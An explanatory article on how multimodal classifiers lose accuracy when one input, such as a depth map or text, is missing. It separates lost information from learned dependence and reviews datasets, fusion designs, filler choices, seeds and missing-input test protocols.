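# Multimodal classifiers with a missing input: measuring robustness and reporting it across seeds and hyperparameters

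## Multimodal classifiers, missing inputs, seeds and hyperparameters

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a category to something using two or more kinds of input, called modalities, such as colour photographs, depth maps, sound recordings or written reports. Because these inputs carry different information, a model that receives all of them usually classifies better than a model that receives only one. But if an input is missing when the model is in use, accuracy often drops, sometimes below that of a simpler model trained without that input. Researchers have proposed many methods for limiting the drop, and they often rank those methods on differences of a point or two.

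The example from here on is a classifier that takes two images of a room from the same viewpoint and outputs the type of room, such as bedroom, kitchen or library. One is an ordinary colour picture, called RGB after its red, green and blue channels. The other is a depth map, in which each pixel holds the distance from the camera to the nearest surface. The depth sensor then stops working, and the classifier has to use the colour picture alone.

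### Two datasets of rooms

Researchers mostly test this task on two public datasets, the smaller of which is NYU Depth V2. For *Indoor Segmentation and Support Inference from RGBD Images*, Silberman, Hoiem and colleagues (2012) picked its 1,449 image pairs by hand from video of 464 indoor scenes in three US cities, recorded with a Microsoft Kinect, which captures colour and depth together. The original labels cover 26 scene classes, but papers on room classification usually keep the nine most common and group the rest into a tenth class, "others". The standard split assigns 795 images to training and 654 to testing, and it keeps all images of one scene on the same side, as Gupta, Arbeláez and colleagues point out in *Indoor Scene Understanding with RGB-D Images*. Otherwise, a model could train on one view of a kitchen and be tested on another, which would make the test easier.

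SUN RGB-D is about seven times larger. In *SUN RGB-D*, Song, Lichtenberg and Xiao assembled 10,335 image pairs from four types of sensor and put all the images from each building in either the training set or the test set. The classification task uses only the 19 of 47 scene categories that have more than 80 images, which leaves 4,845 training images and 4,659 test images.

SUN RGB-D and NYU Depth V2 overlap. Song and colleagues captured a little under half of the SUN RGB-D images themselves and took the rest from existing collections, including all 1,449 images of NYU Depth V2, for which they kept the original split. Up to one in seven SUN RGB-D test images is therefore also an NYU Depth V2 test image, so wins on both datasets are not fully independent evidence that a method is better.

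The classes are also very uneven. Bedrooms make up 12.6% of SUN RGB-D and computer rooms 1.0%, so a model could do well on plain accuracy while failing on every computer room. Papers therefore tend to report mean-class accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes:

$$\text{mean-class accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct}_c}{n_c}$$

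Here $C$ is the number of classes and $n_c$ is the number of test images in class $c$. The choice of accuracy measure can change a result by more than the gap between two competing methods. *MSNN-LINet* (Clinger, 2026) reports a mean-class accuracy of 37.8% and a plain accuracy of 30.9% for the same model on NYU Depth V2 with the depth input blanked. All classification scores below are mean-class accuracies.

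### What each input is worth

A natural baseline for a multimodal model with a missing input is a unimodal model, trained and tested on one modality alone. *Dynamic Graph Neural Network with Adaptive Features Selection* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports this baseline for both datasets, using a large image network called ResNet101. Clinger reports it for a smaller network, ResNet18, trained from random weights on the target dataset only. The table compares both with a plain combination of the two inputs.

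| Dataset | Source | RGB alone | Depth alone | Both, simple combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth V2 | Liu and colleagues | 58.3 | 54.6 | 63.5 |
| NYU Depth V2 | Clinger | 40.4 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| SUN RGB-D | Liu and colleagues | 45.2 | 43.7 | 51.3 |
| SUN RGB-D | Clinger | 36.0 | 37.4 | 41.7 |

The absolute levels differ a lot between the two papers, probably mostly because of network size and starting weights. The gain from adding depth to RGB varies less, from five to nine points across all four rows. A classifier that lost its depth map but then matched an RGB-only model would lose only those points. It is less clear which modality is stronger. RGB beats depth in both of Liu and colleagues' rows, while in Clinger depth is slightly ahead on SUN RGB-D and nearly tied with RGB on NYU Depth V2. The value of depth also depends on how the model processes it. In the baseline that Song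 and colleagues published with their dataset, which used features from a network trained on scene photographs, adding depth to RGB raised accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.0%.

### Where the inputs meet

Fusion is the step where a model combines its modalities. Here $x_r$ is the RGB image, $x_d$ is the depth map, $[a;b]$ is the array formed by joining $a$ and $b$, and $\hat{y}$ is the list of class scores. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

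Fusion at the input stacks the depth map onto the colour image as a fourth channel and passes the stack through a single network $f$:

$$\hat{y} = f([x_r; x_d])$$

Fusion at intermediate features runs a separate network on each input, joins the two lists of numbers that come out (the features), and hands the joined list to a final classifier $g$:

$$\hat{y} = g([h_r(x_r); h_d(x_d)])$$

Fusion at the class scores trains a complete classifier for each modality and averages, or simply adds, their scores:

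$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_r(x_r) + s_d(x_d)\right)$$

Papers usually call these early, intermediate and late fusion, but they use the names inconsistently. Clinger uses "early" for the four-channel stack, while *Fusion Anything* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it for methods that join features before a joint prediction, which is the second formula above. Anyone comparing "early fusion" results across papers has to check what each model does. Some designs fit none of the three categories well. Clinger's model, LINet, has a colour stream, a depth stream and a third stream that takes in signals from the other two at every layer.

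Cui and colleagues ran seven fusion methods of these kinds on a wide range of datasets and found that the ranking changed substantially from one dataset to the next, so no method can be assumed best by default.

How a classifier can handle a missing depth map depends on the fusion type. With score fusion, one can drop the depth term and use $s_r(x_r)$ by itself. With input fusion, the network takes four channels, so something has to fill the fourth, commonly zeros. The version of LINet without any special training for missing inputs scores 43.5% on SUN RGB-D with both inputs, but 15.0% once Clinger blanks the depth stream. Random guessing among 19 classes would give about 5%, and the plain RGB model scores 36.0%. The multimodal model without its depth map does far worse than the RGB model because joint training left its colour stream unable to classify well alone.

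### Missing, noisy and partly missing

A modality is missing when the model receives nothing from it, and degraded when the model receives something flawed, such as a depth map with holes, noise or the wrong scale. In *GeomPrompt*, Jaganathan and Vela (2026) build a different remedy for each condition. They study segmentation, where a model labels every pixel instead of the whole room, so their numbers do not carry over directly to room classification. They simulate missing depth by setting every depth pixel to zero. This lowers the mean intersection over union, a 0-to-100 measure of how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 51.2 to 41.7 for one existing segmentation model and from 52.7 to 43.4 for another.

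Ordinary depth maps are already somewhat degraded. The Kinect projects infrared light, and in *NYU Depth Dataset V2*, Silberman, Kohli and colleagues attribute the gaps in its maps to shadows caused by the distance between emitter and camera, and to surfaces that are shiny or reflect little light. For the labelled images, they provide both the raw maps and versions with the gaps filled in. Song and colleagues patched many of their depth maps using neighbouring video frames. Benchmark depth maps can therefore be much cleaner than those a robot records in a corridor.

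Two papers can both report results with "depth missing" and have run quite different tests, because what an all-zero input represents depends on how the training data were prepared. In the SUN RGB-D data as Clinger uses it, a depth value of zero marks a pixel with no reading, so an all-zero depth map is the extreme case of the maps with holes that the network was trained on. In a version with the holes filled in, the same all-zero map is unlike anything in the training data.

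The causes of loss in practice are varied:

- Sensors fail, and even working ones lose readings on glass and mirrors or beyond their range.
- The device in use may be cheaper than the one that collected the training data. The Intel RealSense in SUN RGB-D weighs 0.077 pounds against 4.5 for the second Kinect, and Song and colleagues found its raw depth noisier, with more missing values and little reliability past about 3.5 metres. A cheaper product might have no depth sensor at all.
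- Privacy can remove the other modality. A household may accept a depth map of its bedroom and refuse a colour photograph.
- In medicine, a classifier that trained on a scan plus a blood test will meet patients who never had the scan, perhaps because the doctor saw no reason to order it.

A missing medical test gives information about the patient because a doctor chose not to order it, whereas a sensor breaks regardless of which room it is in. Partial loss can also depend on what is being measured. For example, depth maps full of holes are probably more common in bathrooms with mirrors than in bedrooms.

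### Runs, seeds and sweeps

A run is one complete training of a model, from its starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to a final score. Researchers divide the images into three sets. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on the training set. Researchers then use the validation set, which they keep out of training, to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure the version they chose. The test score is an unbiased estimate of the model's performance only if nobody used the test images to make a choice.

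SUN RGB-D has no official validation set. Clinger set aside 20% of the training images, about 970, made the choices on those, and then retrained on all 4,845. *MULTIBENCH++* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of fusion methods, reuses the test set as the validation set, so any choice based on validation score is based on test score, and the final number will tend to be too high. Its split sizes for NYU Depth V2 (795 training, 414 validation and 654 test images) add up to 1,863, but the dataset has only 1,449 images. Most likely the 414 validation images are among the 795 training images, in which case only 381 should remain for training.

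Even a proper validation set is a poor guide to how high the test score will be. On NYU Depth V2, Clinger's RGB-only model reached 62.3% on validation images and 40.4% on test images, and late fusion reached 69.5% and 49.3%. The four baselines (RGB, depth, early and late fusion) ranked in the same order on both sets, which is enough for choosing between methods. One probable reason for the gaps is that test rooms differ from training rooms. Clinger documents this on SUN RGB-D, where 73% of the classroom images in the test set come from the second Kinect, against 31% in training. Another probable reason is that picking the best of many validation scores favours scores that are high partly by chance.

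That selection concerns hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training. One is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Another is the modality dropout rate, the probability that training blanks a whole input stream for a given image so that the model learns to work without it. In a sweep, researchers train the model with many different hyperparameter values and keep those with the best validation score. Each of Clinger's sweeps had 500 trials, with an optimiser that used earlier results to pick the next values to try. LINet got one sweep with modality dropout and another without. The sweep with modality dropout selected a rate of 0.48 for SUN RGB-D.

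A seed is the number that starts a run's random-number generator. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and which images lose a stream to modality dropout. Repeating a run with the same code and hyperparameters but a new seed gives a different model with a somewhat different accuracy. There can be good reasons to prefer one learning rate to another, but there are none for preferring one seed to another, so a high score from a particular seed is luck.

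The effect of chance on results varies, and papers often don't report it. Cui and colleagues used three seeds in one experiment to vary which labelled examples their model received. Clinger reports a single figure per method, as do Liu and colleagues. Without repeated runs, readers can't determine the standard deviation (the spread between runs) or the standard error (the uncertainty of their mean).

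### A lead of one point

Liu and colleagues report 57.7% on SUN RGB-D and 70.4% on NYU Depth V2 for their full method, ahead of the best earlier results in their comparison by 0.4 and 1.1 points. NYU Depth V2 has 654 test images, so 1.1 points is about seven images if the classes are of equal size. On SUN RGB-D, they tried five values for the number of local image regions that the model links into a graph. The best value, 16, gave the reported 57.7%. Using 25 regions instead lowered the score by 1.6 points, four times the lead over the earlier method. Their method may still be better than its predecessors. It beats their own simple combination of the two inputs by more than six points on each dataset, which would be hard to put down to luck, but the narrow lead over the previous best is much weaker evidence of improvement.

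That comparison is simpler because both inputs are present. A claim about robustness also depends on which input was missing, what replaced it, and whether the score is the average or the worst across the input conditions. What does a reader need to know before believing a paper's report that method A is one point more robust than method B?

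## Why accuracy falls when an input is missing

A classifier trained on colour pictures and depth maps loses accuracy for two reasons when the depth map is missing. The depth map holds information about the room that the colour picture lacks. The model has also learned to depend on the depth map, so it makes worse use of the colour picture than a model trained only on colour pictures. Better training can reduce this dependence but can't restore the missing information, so a claim about robustness is hard to judge unless the two effects are measured separately.

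### Lost information and learned dependence

The measurement takes three accuracies. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the multimodal model's accuracy with both inputs, $A_{\text{miss}}$ is the same model's accuracy with depth removed, and $A_{\text{uni}}$ is the accuracy of a unimodal reference, here an RGB-only model. Then

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{miss}} = (A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{uni}}) + (A_{\text{uni}} - A_{\text{miss}})$$

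The equation holds for any three numbers, because $A_{\text{uni}}$ cancels out. The first bracket is the information loss and the second is the dependence loss.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a multimodal model scores 70 with both RGB and depth and 55 without depth, while a model trained only on RGB scores 63. Of the 15 points lost, 7 come from the missing information (70 − 63) and 8 from the model's learned dependence on depth (63 − 55). Someone with only a colour camera would do better with the RGB-only model. A method that raises the multimodal model's score without depth from 55 to 63 removes all of the dependence loss.

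The dependence loss can be negative. *Negative Co-learning to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Drop* (2025) calls the effect positive co-learning when training on several modalities makes a model better at using one of them alone, and negative co-learning when it makes the model worse.

The split depends on the quality of the reference. If the RGB-only model is small or badly tuned, $A_{\text{uni}}$ comes out too low, which overstates the information loss and understates the dependence loss. Without a reference, the two losses can't be separated. *ASM-6D* (2026), which estimates the position and shape of objects, reports that its median error in overall depth rises from 2.5% to 28.8% when the model gets no depth input. It notes that this increase measures the model's reliance on depth, since a model trained on RGB alone might do better.

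*Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) found that the segmentation model CMNeXt lost about 15 points without its RGB camera, even with depth, lidar and an event camera (which records changes in brightness) still running. The paper attributes this to too much reliance on RGB. The size of the loss can't show that by itself, because RGB may carry the most information. The other four models in the benchmark lost less without RGB, which is better evidence that CMNeXt relies on it too much.

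For room classification, Clinger's scores for LINet allow the full calculation. The references in the table are the single-modality ResNet18 models.

| Dataset | Lost input | Modality dropout | Both inputs | Reference | Input missing | Total loss | Information loss | Dependence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN RGB-D | Depth | No | 43.5 | 36.0 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| SUN RGB-D | RGB | No | 43.5 | 37.4 | 14.4 | 29.1 | 6.1 | 23.0 |
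| SUN RGB-D | Depth | Yes | 45.2 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| SUN RGB-D | RGB | Yes | 45.2 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| NYU Depth V2 | Depth | No | 50.1 | 40.4 | 27.0 | 23.1 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| NYU Depth V2 | RGB | No | 50.1 | 40.2 | 16.1 | 34.0 | 9.9 | 24.1 |
| NYU Depth V2 | Depth | Yes | 50.8 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| NYU Depth V2 | RGB | Yes | 50.8 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 10.5 | 10.6 | −0.1 |

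Without modality dropout, dependence accounts for 58% to 79% of the total loss. With dropout, the dependence loss nearly disappears, and most of the remaining loss is due to lost information. The differences between the rows with and without dropout are large enough to take seriously, but the smaller numbers are not. The −0.1 in the last row is not evidence of positive co-learning, because the results come from single runs and the references for the three-stream model use only one stream.

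Clinger also pretrained LINet on ScanNet, a larger set of indoor RGB and depth frames. Without modality dropout, this version scored 48.0% on SUN RGB-D with both inputs and 36.5% with RGB only. The reference model, which scored 36.0%, was not pretrained on ScanNet. An RGB-only model with the same pretraining would probably score higher than 36.0%, so the 36.5% does not show that the dependence has gone.

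### How one modality comes to dominate training

Dependence begins with the way the modalities share one training signal. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss, the number that records how wrong the model's predictions are. Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, write out the gradient for a model that joins features before a shared classifier. For the depth network, with weights $\theta_d$ and features $z_d = h_d(x_d)$, it is

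$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_d} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}} \cdot \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial z_d} \cdot \frac{\partial z_d}{\partial \theta_d}$$

The factor $\partial L / \partial \hat{y}$ depends on how wrong the joint prediction is, and it is the same for both networks. If the RGB network learns quickly and already classifies a training image correctly, this factor is close to zero, and the depth network gets almost no correction, even if its features are poor.

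For example, in a two-class model that adds the RGB and depth scores and trains with the standard classification loss (cross-entropy), the shared factor for the correct class is its predicted probability minus 1. An untrained depth network that outputs scores of (0, 0) would, by itself, give the correct class a probability of 0.5, so the factor is −0.5. When an RGB network that outputs (4, 0) is added, the joint probability rises to 0.982 and the factor shrinks to −0.018. The depth network is still untrained, but the correction it receives is about 28 times smaller.

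In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025), the visual part of a model trained jointly on video and sound stayed below 48% accuracy, although a model trained on the visual input alone reached 53.4%. The audio part, which dominated, also fell slightly short of the 65.0% that a model trained on audio alone reached. *MOSAIC* (2026) traces the idea behind this result to work from 2020 showing that modalities overfit at different rates, and to two papers from 2022, one on networks fitting the easiest modality first and the other on competition between modalities.

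The faster-learning modality dominates joint training, even if it is less informative. *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (2023) reports that joint training on CREMA-D, a dataset of videos of actors expressing emotions, under-uses the visual input even though it is more informative than the audio. Vo and colleagues strengthened the weaker network's gradients and damped the stronger one's, which raised accuracy on CREMA-D by 9.9 points over plain joint training, averaged over five seeds. A gain that large suggests that plain joint training left a lot of information in the weaker input unused.

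Chance can also affect how much accuracy falls. *Modality Competition* (2022) proves, for a simplified network, that the random starting weights give one modality a slight lead in matching each class's pattern, and that the neurons then learn from that modality and not the other. The leading modality can differ from class to class. If something similar happens in larger networks, a model trained with one seed could recognise kitchens mainly from colour and a model trained with another mainly from depth, and the two would lose different amounts of accuracy when the depth sensor failed.

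When one input dominates, removing it should lower accuracy far more than removing the neglected input. Clinger's ScanNet training fits this pattern. Without modality dropout, LINet scored 99.8% there with both inputs, 94.6% with RGB only and 27.4% with depth only. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that sentiment models that rely on a dominant modality are sensitive to noise or gaps in that modality.

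On SUN RGB-D, though, LINet lost nearly all its accuracy whichever input was missing, which dominance by one input can't explain. Clinger calls this pathway collapse. After training without modality dropout, the full network classified about 95% of the training images correctly, but each stream alone classified only about 20% correctly, because the two had learned complementary halves of a joint pattern.

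### Layers that only ever saw both inputs

Dominance concerns the separate networks, but the layers that combine them can also fail. In LINet, each combining layer adds a depth term to an RGB term, then rescales the sum using an average and spread estimated during training. If depth is blank, the depth term is zero, and the average and spread no longer fit the sum. This mismatch probably contributes to the collapse, although Clinger does not test it separately.

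Cross-attention has a similar problem. In a cross-attention layer, each position in the RGB image collects information from the depth map by taking a weighted average over all depth positions:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = 1$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from depth position $j$, and the weight $a_{ij}$ is large if that position is relevant to RGB position $i$. For example, the part of the image that shows a table might collect the depth of the table and the floor under it. If the depth map is missing and every position is filled with the same $v_0$, then every $o_i$ equals $v_0$, because the weights add up to 1. The later layers then receive the same summary of the surroundings for every part of every room, which never happened in training.

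Transformers, the networks in which cross-attention is most common, can handle a missing input without filler. Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, point out that a transformer can mask the absent positions so that the weighted average skips them. Masking removes a misleading value, but the network's learned weights still come from training in which both inputs were always present.

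### What a blank input adds to the scores

A blank input can also do harm by producing scores of its own. Take score fusion with two classes, bedroom and bathroom. The RGB classifier gives a photograph of a bedroom the scores (2.0, 1.0), which is correct. The depth sensor has failed, so the depth classifier receives an image of zeros and gives (−0.5, 1.5). The sum is

$$(2.0,\ 1.0) + (-0.5,\ 1.5) = (1.5,\ 2.5)$$

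and the model answers "bathroom". Averaging instead of adding halves both numbers and changes nothing.

The depth classifier gives those same two scores for every blank map, so a failed sensor always adds 2.0 in favour of bathroom. Every room that the RGB classifier labels a bedroom by a margin of less than 2.0 is then classified as a bathroom. Mirrors leave holes in raw depth maps, so a depth classifier might well learn to associate maps full of zeros with bathrooms. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025), a general review of methods for filling in missing data, warns that filling with zeros biases results where the true average isn't zero, and that a zero can also be a real observation.

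In this example, leaving out the depth term returns the scores to (2.0, 1.0). If the RGB classifier was trained separately, the model without depth is identical to the RGB-only reference, so its dependence loss is exactly zero. A large dependence loss can therefore come from the tester's choice of filler as well as from joint training.

Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, describe this happening in a system they had deployed, which combines five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images. The missing inputs are detector scores rather than modalities, but the arithmetic is much the same. With no evidence, the system should return a probability near 0.5 that an image is AI-generated. Replacing all five scores with zeros gave 0.0006, because a zero from a detector means "certainly real". Using missing-value markers instead, which the team had chosen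 as the safe option, gave 0.9995, and using each detector's average score gave 0.5990. In one test on a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the remaining detector gave a probability of 0.019, but the combined system returned 0.9985.

Accuracy fell because the combining model had never seen a missing score in training. When Singh and colleagues deleted half the scores at random, accuracy was 83.7% with averages as filler, 73.3% with missing-value markers and 69.7% with zeros. After they retrained the model separately with each filler, the choice of filler hardly affected accuracy, which was about 90% with markers or zeros.

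### Evidence from text and images

Most of the systematic measurements of these losses use text and images. In 2022, Ma and colleagues tested a transformer called ViLT on three tasks: predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries (MM-IMDb), identifying dishes from photographs and recipe text (UPMC Food-101), and detecting hateful memes (Hateful Memes). They trained it on complete data and then removed the text from 70% of the test examples. On Food-101, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 65.9%, below the 71.5% of a model trained on images alone. On MM-IMDb, the score, an average of F1 (explained below) over genres, fell from 55.3 to 31.2, below the image-only model's 35.0. On Hateful Memes, the multimodal model still scored higher than the image-only model, 60.2 against 56.3. This test is easier for the multimodal model than removing all the text, because 30% of the test examples still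 had theirs.

They also found that the best place to combine the modalities depended on the dataset. Early fusion lets text and image interact from the transformer's first layer, while late fusion lets them interact only in its last. With most of the text missing, late fusion did better on Food-101 (69.1% to 65.9%) and early fusion did better on Hateful Memes (60.2 to 57.8). On MM-IMDb the two were 0.2 points apart, which is too close to call from one figure each. One clear win for each design is enough to show that neither is always best. On Food-101, even late fusion did worse than the image-only model.

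*Do More Modalities Always Help?* is a much larger study, designed to compare exactly the three accuracies in the identity. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on each of three datasets, for a total of 27 settings. Three of the models combine features from a standard text network and a standard image network, one by joining them, one with a learned gate that weights them, and one with cross-attention. Three more do the same with larger, more recent networks. Two are built on CLIP, which encodes text and images separately and combines them only at the end, and one is built on BLIP-2, a vision-language model. The datasets are Hateful Memes, chest X-rays with their reports (IU-XRay), and SNLI-VE, where the model decides whether a picture supports or contradicts a sentence.

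Each setting has three regimes: training and testing with both inputs, training and testing with text only, and training with both but testing with text only. The text-only reference has the same architecture as the multimodal model, with a null input in place of the image throughout training and testing, so it is a closer match than the references in the room-classification table. The scores are F1 averaged over three runs. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds.

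Removing the image lowered accuracy by 4.74 points on average, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. The multimodal model without its image did worst in all 27 settings. The model with both inputs beat the text-only reference in 26 of them and tied with it at 66.93 in the other. The reference's lead over the multimodal model without its image was sometimes very small. In one Hateful Memes setting it was 0.03 points, far less than the spread between runs.

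The average drop of 4.74 points splits into 1.43 points of information loss and 3.31 of dependence loss. A text-only model would have avoided the dependence loss, which is about 70% of the drop. A few large losses pull these averages up (the median total loss is 3.45), and the split varies a lot between settings. The table shows contrasting settings, including a test in which Sui and colleagues removed the text instead of the image.

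| Dataset and model | Lost input | Both inputs | Reference | Input missing | Total loss | Information loss | Dependence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | Image | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 20.29 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| SNLI-VE, cross-attention | Text | 86.64 | 68.74 | 64.48 | 22.16 | 17.90 | 4.26 |
| SNLI-VE, CLIP with joined features | Image | 78.05 | 78.01 | 72.77 | 5.28 | 0.04 | 5.24 |
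| IU-XRay, joined features | Image | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 5.71 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
| Hateful Memes, cross-attention | Image | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 11.19 | 0.41 | 10.78 |

The first two rows describe the same model, which loses about the same accuracy whichever input is missing. The loss comes mostly from dependence when the image is missing and mostly from lost information when the text is missing, since an image is of little use without a sentence to check it against. The image-only reference for SNLI-VE scored 68.74 with a standard deviation of 0.00 over three runs, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every question. If so, the cross-attention model without its image did worse than a constant answer. In the CLIP row, including the image raised accuracy by 0.04 points, and removing it lowered accuracy by 5.28 points.

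Cross-attention models lost an average of 7.4 points, compared with 4.6 for models that join features, 4.1 for gated models and 2.3 for CLIP models. But a cross-attention model also had the smallest loss, 0.08 points, and on IU-XRay the standard cross-attention model lost less than the one with joined features. The dataset made at least as much difference, with average losses of 9.1 points on SNLI-VE, 3.1 on IU-XRay and 2.0 on Hateful Memes.

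Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about pictures. The multimodal model answered 50.8% correctly with the right picture, 39.9% with a picture from another question and 38.9% with no picture, while a text-only model answered 47.2% correctly. Removing the picture lowered accuracy about as much as supplying the wrong one, as one would expect if the model treats a null input as evidence.

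Sui and colleagues also looked for signs of the dependence in the weights. A layer's weight matrix responds more strongly to some input directions than to others, and the few strongest span its principal subspace. The researchers measured the average angle between this subspace in each multimodal model and in its text-only reference. In the SNLI-VE cross-attention model, the angle was about 16 degrees in a cross-attention layer and about 2 degrees in the final classifier. Across the 27 settings, after adjusting for differences in scale between model families, the angle and the loss from removing the image had a correlation of 0.91.

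The correlation doesn't establish that the rotation causes the loss, because both could result from something else, such as the amount of training. SNLI-VE has 353,482 training examples and IU-XRay has 2,928, so even with fewer passes through the data, the SNLI-VE models had far more updates in which to drift from their references and become dependent on images. The correlation also uses only 27 data points from three datasets. An intervention provides some evidence that the rotation contributes to the loss. Rotating one layer partway back towards the reference recovered 8.1 of the 15.5 points of dependence loss in the SNLI-VE cross-attention model, but only 0.01 of 6.9 points in BLIP-2.

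It is also unclear whether the problem starts in the layers that combine the inputs. Sui and colleagues measured, at successive stages, how much further towards the wrong class the misclassified examples lay than the correctly classified ones. In the standard SNLI-VE models, this gap was already present in the text features, before any fusion. In the cross-attention model, it was 0.46 at that point, 0.37 to 0.41 in the cross-attention layers and 0.44 at the final classifier. These results are as consistent with an under-trained text network as with faulty fusion, and some of the gap would exist in any classifier because some sentences are harder than others.

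All of these settings pair text with images. None includes sensor data such as depth, or the physiological recordings in *MuteBench* (2026), a benchmark of missing clinical inputs. Colour and depth images of a room share more information than a sentence and a photograph do, so the proportions of the two losses may well differ. In Clinger's single runs on room classification, dependence was also the larger loss for a model trained without modality dropout.

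## Designing the missing-input test

Clinger and Sui and colleagues measured their losses by training a model on complete pairs and then removing one input from every test example. Other papers remove the input from only some test examples, remove it from the training data as well, or replace it with something else. These choices can change a score by tens of points. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods for recognising emotion and sentiment from the text, sound and video of people speaking. One method, MMIN, had an F1 of 85.0 at telling positive from negative film reviews with only the text, and 52.3 with only sound and video. When the test removed inputs at random, it scored 59.0 under one rule and 67.3 under another.

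### Always absent or sometimes absent

Missing-input tests use a fixed or a random protocol, and *CyIN* (2026), a paper on incomplete text, sound and video, uses both. The fixed protocol removes the same inputs from every example, as if a sensor had broken or had never been installed. The random protocol chooses the missing inputs separately for each example, up to a set rate, which is more like a wireless link that drops out now and then.

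For a classifier with two inputs, of which only depth can fail, the random test gives no information beyond the fixed one. If each test image loses its depth map with probability $r$, whatever the image shows, the expected accuracy is a weighted average of two numbers:

$$A(r) = (1-r)\,A_{\text{full}} + r\,A_{\text{miss}}$$

Without modality dropout, Clinger's LINet scores 43.5% on SUN RGB-D with both inputs and 15.0% without depth. If depth is missing from 70% of examples, it should score about 24%, the average of those two scores weighted by how often each case occurs. This calculation works for accuracy and mean-class accuracy, but not for measures like F1 that aren't averages over examples.

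A score at a single missing rate can hide how much accuracy a model loses on the examples with a missing input. On Food-101, the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' transformer fell from 91.9% to 65.9% when 70% of the test examples lost their text. By the formula, it got only about 55% of the examples without text right. That is about 17 points below the image-only model, although the published scores differ by only 6 points.

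The missing rate can also change which method scores higher. Suppose method A scores 52 with both inputs and 30 without depth, while method B scores 50 and 36. At a missing rate of 20%, A leads by 47.6 to 47.2. At 70%, B leads by 40.2 to 36.6. A random test makes sense for someone who knows how often the sensor fails and wants the average accuracy at that rate, but reporting only a 20% rate may favor the method that is more accurate on complete data.

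A method that does well when some examples lack an input may not do well when every test example lacks it. Sui and colleagues tested three existing methods for missing inputs with the image absent from every test example. In seven of nine comparisons, the method did worse than the ordinary multimodal model with a null token in place of the image. On Hateful Memes, for example, Flex-MoE scored 47.6, while the ordinary model with the null token scored 57.6. The two exceptions were both on SNLI-VE. Sui and colleagues think the methods often did worse because many of them expect several modalities and only partial gaps, so that the remaining inputs can make up for the missing ones. They were promoting their own method, though, and may have tuned the rivals less carefully.

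Papers also mean different things by a missing rate of 70%:

- In *Buffer replay enhances the robustness of multimodal learning under missing-modality* (2025), it can mean that 70% of examples lack the image, or that 35% lack the image and 35% lack the text.
- Lin and colleagues count missing inputs across the whole dataset. With three inputs and at least one left in each example, the rate can't go above two thirds, so their "0.7" setting leaves every example with exactly one input.
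- Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *MissBench*, another benchmark of emotion and sentiment, drop each of $M$ inputs independently with probability $r$ and exclude the cases in which all of them vanish.

Excluding those cases lowers the real rate. By Pham and colleagues' formula, the share of examples that lose a given input is

$$\frac{r - r^M}{1 - r^M}$$

With three inputs and $r = 0.7$, the realised missing rate is 54%, although the paper describes it as close to $r$. With two inputs, it is 41%, and no value of $r$ can bring it above half. A test that applies this rule to RGB and depth at "70%" would therefore be much milder than the label suggests.

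### Complete or incomplete training data

"Robustness to missing modalities" can refer to two questions that need different tests. One is how a model trained on complete data will perform if a sensor fails later. The other is how well a model can learn from data with gaps, which matters to a hospital whose old records have the same gaps as its future ones.

*MuteBench* is the most thorough test of the hospital's problem. It covers nine clinical and physiological datasets with over 390,000 samples, including heart tracings (ECGs), sleep recordings and intensive-care records. The researchers trained six fusion architectures on complete data, on data with whole channels missing at rates of 20% and 50%, and on data with gaps in time covering 20% or 50% of each channel. That makes 270 configurations, each run with three seeds, for a total of 810 runs. The seed and the sample's ID number together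 determine each mask, so every architecture gets the same missing signals and easier masks can't give one an advantage.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Losing whole channels lowered AUROC more than losing stretches of time on seven of the nine datasets. Mixture-of-experts models, which contain several sub-networks and a router that chooses among them, had the largest drop in AUROC from missing channels in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and missing-channel rate.

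The second result is weaker than it appears, because one of the models that the benchmark counts as "channel-independent" also uses a mixture of experts, and another of the three families contains a single model. Both exceptions come from WESAD, where the mixture-of-experts family lost the least performance. WESAD contains two wrist-sensor signals and is the only one of the nine datasets with just two channels, so it is the closest to a colour picture and a depth map. In the ECG datasets, each of 12 leads counts as a modality. The leads record the same heartbeat from different angles, so losing one should reduce performance far less than losing one of two cameras.

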